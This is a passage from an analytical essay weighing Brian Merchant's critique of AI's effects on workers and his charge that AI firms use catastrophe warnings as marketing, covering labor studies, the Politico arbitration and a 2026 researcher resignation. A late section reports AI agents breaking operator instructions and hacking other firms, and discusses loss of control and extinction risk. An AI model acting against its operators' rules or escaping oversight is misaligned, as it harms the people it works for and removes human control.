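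The comparison with the Luddites is imperfect here, because an apprentice could work a wide frame with little training, while someone who corrects a translation still has to know both languages. A bad draft can also take as long to fix as a new one takes to write. In that case the work needs as much skill as before, but the client no longer pays for it. The translators' complaint is then about bargaining power, which fits Merchant's argument better than "deskilling" does.

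The series does not show how common these experiences are. People whose work AI has improved, or hardly touched, had no reason to answer a call with that title, and those who did answer were mostly people whom a newsletter critical of AI could reach. Merchant concedes that the sample is "a little bit self selecting," which understates the problem. Anonymity protects workers from retaliation but also keeps employers from giving their side. The accounts are good evidence of how the harm happens, particularly where strangers in different trades describe the same sequence of steps, but measuring its extent requires data on people who did not volunteer.

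### What the labor-market studies found

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard collected such data in Denmark for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). In late 2023 and in 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in eleven occupations where chatbots looked useful, including journalism, teaching and software development. They then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers who had started using chatbots with those who had not. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time. Humlum told Ivanova that the transition seemed "much smaller and much slower" than the technology's potential would suggest.

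This seriously weakens the claim that AI had already hurt most office workers by 2024, but it counts less against Merchant's claim that managers use AI as a threat. He told Bateman that AI is always "waiting at the gate" when workers think of organizing or asking for a raise. Such a threat would hold down pay for AI users and non-users alike, so comparing the two groups could miss the effect. Most Danish workers also belong to unions, and Merchant would expect that to give bosses less room to use AI against them. But he has no figures of his own showing that the threat has lowered anyone's pay.

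Freelancers have done worse. For *Who Is AI Replacing?*, first circulated in 2023, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied more than a million job postings on a large freelancing site. After ChatGPT's release, postings for work that AI could readily do, such as writing and programming, fell 21 percent relative to postings for work it was less able to do. After image generators came out, postings for image work fell 17 percent. Those are large drops for less than a year, but they count only job postings on one website, and some clients may have taken their work elsewhere.

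Young workers are the other group for whom there is evidence of losses. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records of millions of American workers from ADP, a payroll processing company. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age until mid-2025. Employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The study found little change in pay.

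Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which could explain some of these losses. The Stanford economists tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm and by excluding technology firms, and the pattern remained. They also found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Young workers did not see such losses in occupations where people use AI to help with a task they still do themselves. This finding is close to Merchant's point about how employers use a machine, though it may only reflect which tasks AI can finish without help.

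The three results conflict less than they appear to, because a company that wants to save on labor will usually find it easier to commission less freelance work or leave a junior post empty than to dismiss permanent staff or cut their pay. Von Ahn described roughly this policy at Duolingo. Merchant was therefore probably right about where to look for the harm, but his evidence does not show that it had spread far beyond freelancers and new entrants. All three studies also measured AI much weaker than the systems of late 2026.

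### How good the software has to be

Merchant thinks people spend too much time asking how powerful AI is. He told Bateman that what mattered throughout two centuries of automation was "what can management do with it." A manager can use a mediocre tool to justify a layoff. A company can also persuade customers to accept something worse at a lower price and drive its competitors out of business.

Some managers have acted on belief alone. Coacci reports that Eric Vaughan, who runs the software company IgniteTech, replaced about 80 percent of his staff because they weren't adapting to AI quickly enough, and told Fortune he would do it again. The Swedish payments company Klarna boasted that its chatbot had let it stop hiring people for a year. Then its chief executive admitted that the quality was lower and that the company would start hiring again, according to Ivanova. Klarna's reversal shows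 a limit to Merchant's argument, because managers can use a poor tool for a while, but customers notice. Bateman suggested to Merchant that the wave of AI layoffs would end fairly quickly if the technology flopped.

So capability does matter to his case, and his account of it is dated. In July 2026 he said that AI could produce decent "rote code" that people still had to check. He also said that generative AI was teaching the public to put up with being wrong 10 percent of the time, and wondered whether 96 percent accuracy would be good enough for most tasks. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The models still make mistakes, and somebody still has to answer for the result, but this work is far more advanced than rote code. An error rate also means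 little without knowing how often a person would get the same task wrong and how much work it takes to catch the mistakes.

If AI could replace many skilled workers at equal or better quality, Merchant's complaint about shoddy goods would no longer apply, and customers would lose their reason to side with workers. Deskilling would turn out to be a step towards replacement, since no one would need translators even to correct drafts. The argument about power would become more urgent, because the software's owners could keep most of what they used to pay in wages. Merchant has a partial answer, that society should decide what it wants machines to do whether or not they can do it. How well the software works doesn't settle that question, because it is about values.

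Merchant's practical advice would be weakened most. Workers can bargain because an employer loses money when they stop working, and a strike by people the company can do without costs it very little. If AI keeps getting more capable, workers have more reason to win contracts soon, while employers still need their labor.

### The Politico contract

Merchant told Bateman that union contracts were the best examples he had seen of workers settling their differences with a boss enthusiastic about AI, and he cited Politico, a political news company. The PEN Guild, which represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, signed its first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires management to give 60 days' notice of any new AI tool that would materially affect people's duties or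 could lead to layoffs, and to bargain over it in good faith. If the company uses AI in gathering news, the work must meet Politico's ethical standards and a human must oversee it.

The union said Politico broke this clause twice. During the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate, Politico published AI-written "Live Summaries" that no editor had read near the top of its home page. It also gave paying subscribers a tool called Report-Builder, which turned Politico's journalism into policy reports of about 500 words. Staff tested Report-Builder by asking what two nonexistent groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about, and it produced a plausible report, according to Semafor's *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*.

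An arbitrator, a private judge whom a company and a union agree to use for disputes about their contract, decided the case. Merchant had reported this in *Journalists win a key battle over AI in the newsroom*, but in the interview he said the case had gone to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces American labor law. The difference matters because the arbitrator was enforcing promises that Politico had made to this union, not a law that protects other workers.

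He ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had violated the contract with both products by giving no notice, not bargaining and providing no human oversight. He wrote that where accuracy and accountability are the baseline, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival" human work. Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision, in a statement printed in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025). They also said that the company had to adapt quickly and did not plan on being left behind. In May 2026, after months of talks, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back the summaries, as the union announced in NewsGuild's *VICTORY*.

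This is the clearest success Merchant can point to, but it was slow. The remedy came 21 months after the union filed its first grievances in August 2024, and AI changed a great deal in that time. The clause also gives journalists a right to notice and negotiation, but not a veto. A better tool, with an editor checking its output, might meet the contract's standards. Politico could then give 60 days' notice, bargain in good faith and, if the two sides didn't agree, perhaps launch it anyway.

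Few workers have even this much. As of 2022, only about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union, according to a Pew survey cited by the Columbia Journalism Review, though another 41 percent said they would join one if they could. American labor law gives the right to bargain collectively to employees but not to independent contractors, so the many freelance translators and illustrators in Merchant's series generally cannot get a contract like Politico's.

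## The charge that AI companies profit from talk of catastrophe

Merchant argues that frightening predictions about AI help to sell it to employers, who can then use it against their staff. He first made this case in *Afraid of AI?*, a Los Angeles Times column published on 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. Elon Musk and hundreds of AI researchers had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Sam Altman had said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology his company was building. Merchant asked why a chief executive would keep telling the public how much his product worried him, and answered that it was good marketing.

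A warning that software could wreck society also implies that the software is extremely powerful. That makes people curious to try it, but Merchant expected most of OpenAI's income to come from contracts with large companies rather than from individual subscribers at $20 a month. The buyer at a large company is a manager hoping to save on labor. Merchant relied on David Noble, a historian of technology, who found that fear drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s. Managers bought machines because they expected their competitors to buy them, whether or not the machines were much use.

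Merchant also objected that talk of an all-powerful machine distracts from nearer problems, such as biased results, misinformation and falling pay for artists and copywriters. He doubted that OpenAI believed its own warnings, because a company that did would not have put its model into Microsoft's Bing search engine for anyone to use. Altman defended early release as a way for OpenAI to make its mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low." Merchant replied that this meant trusting a company that aimed to make $1 billion in revenue the following year.

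The point about managers is convincing, but it explains some warnings better than others. OpenAI had just published a paper estimating that about 19 percent of jobs had at least half their tasks exposed to language models. An executive who read that might well ask about buying the company's software. It is less clear why he would want software that could escape its owner's control, since companies usually prefer tools they can control. The open letter also fits the theory badly, because its signatories asked OpenAI and its rivals to stop.

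In a podcast interview with Justin Hendrix (2023), *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, Merchant said he didn't know whether the strategy was fully conscious, though he thought OpenAI must have noticed that each apocalyptic remark brought more news coverage. Hendrix said in the company's defense that it had published papers on the harms its technology might do, whereas social media executives took two decades and many subpoenas to discuss the harms of their own products. Merchant gave OpenAI some credit for that, but asked why its most alarming claims came just as it began to make money and keep its methods secret.

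### OpenAI's early history

In *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, Merchant looked for evidence of this by tracking when OpenAI spoke of danger and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a person can. His best example is from February 2019, when OpenAI let reporters try a new text generator but said it was too dangerous to release. The story brought the company more attention than anything since its founding. A month later OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, and in July it took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

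The report calls it "immaterial" whether the people involved believe in the risks, and says that many clearly do. The warnings help with marketing either way. This position is stronger than the column's because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. But if sincere and cynical warnings help sales equally, the sales aren't evidence of whether a warning was sincere or correct.

Merchant says OpenAI most often brought up AGI at important moments in its fundraising, but the pattern is looser than that. He notes that OpenAI didn't mention AGI when it announced its $10 billion partnership with Microsoft in January 2023, by far its largest deal up to then. A young company that is nearly always raising money or launching something will also make most of its statements close to a deal, whatever their subject.

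The report is more definite about who the customers are. In 2019 Altman told an audience that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money and planned to build a general intelligence and ask it. Five years later OpenAI's most valuable business was selling to companies, and the consulting firm PwC alone had bought access for 101,000 people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work," which also describes what an employer would buy to replace staff. Merchant thinks this is why the apocalyptic talk never seemed to bother corporate clients.

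In April 2026 Anthropic gave critics a newer example when it limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing the model's skill at hacking. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian that this was "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business." She said the restriction also kept independent experts from checking the claims. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them. The warning was largely true, even if the announcement may well have been good advertising.

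### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was quitting the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives," as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said their safety work was too weak for the pressure the companies were under, not that it was fake. He also said that researchers who saw the danger kept working because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

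Rebecca Solnit's *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026) quotes more of Coxon's announcement. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also said that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Merchant's theory would suggest the opposite, since a company using fear as advertising should sound more alarmed in public.

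Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Other employees of both companies publicly agreed, and two more AI researchers quit.

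Friends and acquaintances began asking Merchant whether AI was going to kill everyone. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (12 September 2026), he answered that it would not, and that they should worry about the AI companies instead. He said the companies had let their AI systems hack other firms, supplied the government with machine-made kill lists and sold software meant to replace workers. AI did such things, he wrote, because people had "programmed, calibrated, and directed" it to.

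Merchant says the industry has been obsessed for years with existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He once spent a long weekend at one of the main conferences for believers in this risk, and he says they commonly put the chance of extinction at 10 to 25 percent. When companies use such warnings to impress investors, customers and governments, he and other critics call it "doom marketing."

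Merchant gives several reasons why earlier resignations had caused less alarm. In 2023, people could easily dismiss AI executives as eccentrics. By 2026, their companies were far richer and their products were everywhere. People had seen how the executives behaved, what AI did to jobs and how data centers harmed the places around them, and the news was full of stories about AI models going rogue.

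Merchant now also sees a use for the fear of extinction. The post's subtitle says the idea "may help fuel the movement" against big tech, whereas in 2023 he complained that it obscured more immediate concerns. Both can be true, because someone who turns against AI companies out of fear of extinction may go on to support a union. But people who worry only about extinction would be satisfied with a safe AI that took over most office work, which would be a defeat for Merchant.

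### Whether fear is good for business

The fear of an AI catastrophe is much older than the AI companies' products. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. *The Singularity Prophets* (Current Affairs, 2020) tells this history. Musk and Altman both warned about AI before OpenAI existed. Merchant's report suggests that Musk was partly trying to hold back Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind against his wishes. That may be right about Musk, but Turing had no AI product to sell. So Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is wrong, at least historically, to call extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. Merchant can still answer that a company may use a fear it didn't invent to sell its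 products.

Some people who voice the fear make sacrifices because of it. Coxon gave up his job ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He may still have profited from the company, since people who resign usually keep the shares they have already earned. But he acted on his fear, whereas Merchant's column had criticized OpenAI for voicing fear while offering its product to everyone. Hubinger stayed, but he told the public before a share sale that his employer had no plan, which was unlikely to promote it. Merchant's side can reply that a company may benefit from a warning even when the speaker gives something up to make it. Richard Seymour argues in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that a technology able to destroy everyone also looks worth an enormous investment, and that the warnings haven't hurt business.

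Warnings of catastrophe do invite regulation, however, and much of the industry behaves as if that were a threat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that political funding groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump attack safety advocates as "doomers." Tyler Johnston (2026) writes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that after Coxon's resignation, industry insiders helped spread the claim that the warnings were a paid campaign, perhaps on behalf of big tech companies. This is awkward for Merchant, because people who want no regulation at all are now making a version of his charge. Safety groups do pay for publicity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them.

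Merchant's report has a partial answer. In 2023 Altman toured Washington and the capitals of Europe calling for regulation, which made him the person politicians consulted about it. A company may welcome rules it helps to write, especially if they burden its rivals, and fight other rules. Fear of AI can also help a company sell to managers while hurting it in Congress. This account is reasonable, but it requires Merchant to say which company gains from which warning.

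A motive for saying something does not make it false, either. Locksmiths profit from talk of burglary, but burglaries do happen. A company's profit motive is a good reason to check its warnings against outside evidence, but it can't support Merchant's flat statement that AI will not exterminate humanity. He bases that statement on his other claim, that AI does harm only as people direct it.

### Models that act against instructions

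A run of incidents in 2026 counts against that claim. In these incidents, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, went outside or against their instructions. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that by November AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control. Skeptics also discuss the incidents. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Claire Lehmann (2026) asked Kaplan what they did and did not show.

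Merchant is right about nearly every case if "directed" means that somebody built the system, gave it a task and connected it to the internet. But if it means that somebody wanted the harmful act, he is wrong whenever a model breaks a rule its operator gave it. He also says the companies "allowed" their systems to hack other firms, which is a weaker claim than saying they directed the hacking, because a company can be responsible for harm it allowed without having ordered it.

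This doesn't undermine his view of who is to blame, but it weakens his reassurance, because a disaster would then need only a careless release and a system pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend. The argument for existential risk doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone, though Merchant describes the risk as AI becoming "sentient or semi-sentient" and turning on humanity. Still, an agent that breaks a rule during a task is a long way from one that could defeat everybody trying to shut it down. The incidents are evidence against Merchant's claim, but they don't establish Hubinger's 10 percent, which is a personal estimate.

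### Why believers keep building

In *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say* (2026), a podcast episode from the week of Coxon's resignation, Merchant asks why the companies are still building AI if they think there is even an outside chance of it killing everyone. Stanciuc describes a trap in which each company believes that stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Altman reasoned this way before OpenAI existed. In a 2015 email to Musk, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

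A few prominent figures seem to mind the outcome less. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Google co-founder Larry Page calling superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and the computer scientist Richard Sutton saying that "we should not resist succession." Merchant's own explanation, he told Hendrix, is that the prospect of huge sums distorts people's judgment.

The fear of competitors explains how sincere people can keep building something they think might kill them. It is also very convenient for anyone who wants to keep the job. Acting on it has a poor record. OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from building advanced AI first, but they gave Google a reason to hurry. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, another competitor.

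In November 2026 people who fear AI used this contradiction to criticize Anthropic. The day before the company's share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first," and uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public." The second accusation closely resembles the charge of doom marketing. Yet signers such as Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the danger is real, and they see no conflict in also objecting to a company that profits from warning about it.

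More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, but not all of them fear extinction. The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that AI might not be so dangerous (Scott Alexander, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, 2026), and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement that wants faster AI development.

Despite the statement, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its IPO, and the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the shares rose 17 percent on the first day. Merchant could say that warnings of catastrophe evidently don't deter investors. But investors may not believe the warnings, in which case the warnings were not why they bought the shares.

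### Merchant's allies and the argument about China

Merchant shares much of his view with the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who had him on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, to discuss AGI as OpenAI's original business plan. On another episode, their guest Nathalie Maréchal regretted that Senator Bernie Sanders had turned his attention from labor rights to extinction risk, which she said went against an "overwhelming scientific consensus." There is no such consensus, as the estimates Merchant himself reports show. But Sanders, a politician with a long record on labor whose attention moved elsewhere, is a fair example of what Merchant feared in 2023.

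Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor, who wrote *End Times Fascism*, joined Merchant for the episode on why believers keep building. He introduced them as critics of rich men who have gained power by forecasting the end of the world and who use real crises to push their products. Other writers on the left are divided over how seriously to take the warnings. Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, argued that the apocalyptic talk makes people overlook data centers and AI weapons. The same day, The Nation ran David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), which urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

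Solnit's position is between theirs. She thinks people suspected Coxon of a publicity stunt because the industry's reputation is so poor, and she doesn't dismiss his warning. But she gives more weight to damage already under way, above all from the natural gas that data centers burn. On this she quotes the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, who two months later signed the statement against Anthropic alongside Soares. So the alliance Merchant hopes for is possible, at least when the target is a company.

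AI companies describe China as their most important rival. Merchant told Bateman that he considers this argument "90% plus specious," a way for the industry to escape regulation or, in Anthropic's case, win government contracts. When Bateman asked about the other 10 percent, Merchant answered that China already had a nasty surveillance state and that the United States was hardly a good steward of AI. He pointed to reports that the American military had used Claude in its operations in Venezuela and Iran. He was more worried about officers who let software choose targets and then feel less responsible for the deaths.

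Bateman replied that AI could get better and strengthen an adversary's industry and army. Merchant did not really answer this. He had said that the Luddites' Britain faced no rival racing to build the first power looms, but Britain did fear losing its lead, and it banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824. His comparison of the two governments' conduct also doesn't help a country that has to live next to China, and a reader in Taiwan might worry more than he does.

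Solnit cites a case that is more useful to Merchant. In September 2026, CNN reported that an American intelligence report prepared with AI had falsely described nuclear components aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East. One source said it "almost started a war." This supports Merchant's view that careless military use of AI is dangerous now, whoever is ahead. But nobody had directed the software to invent the cargo, and a war between two nuclear powers could be a catastrophe on the scale he tells people not to worry about.
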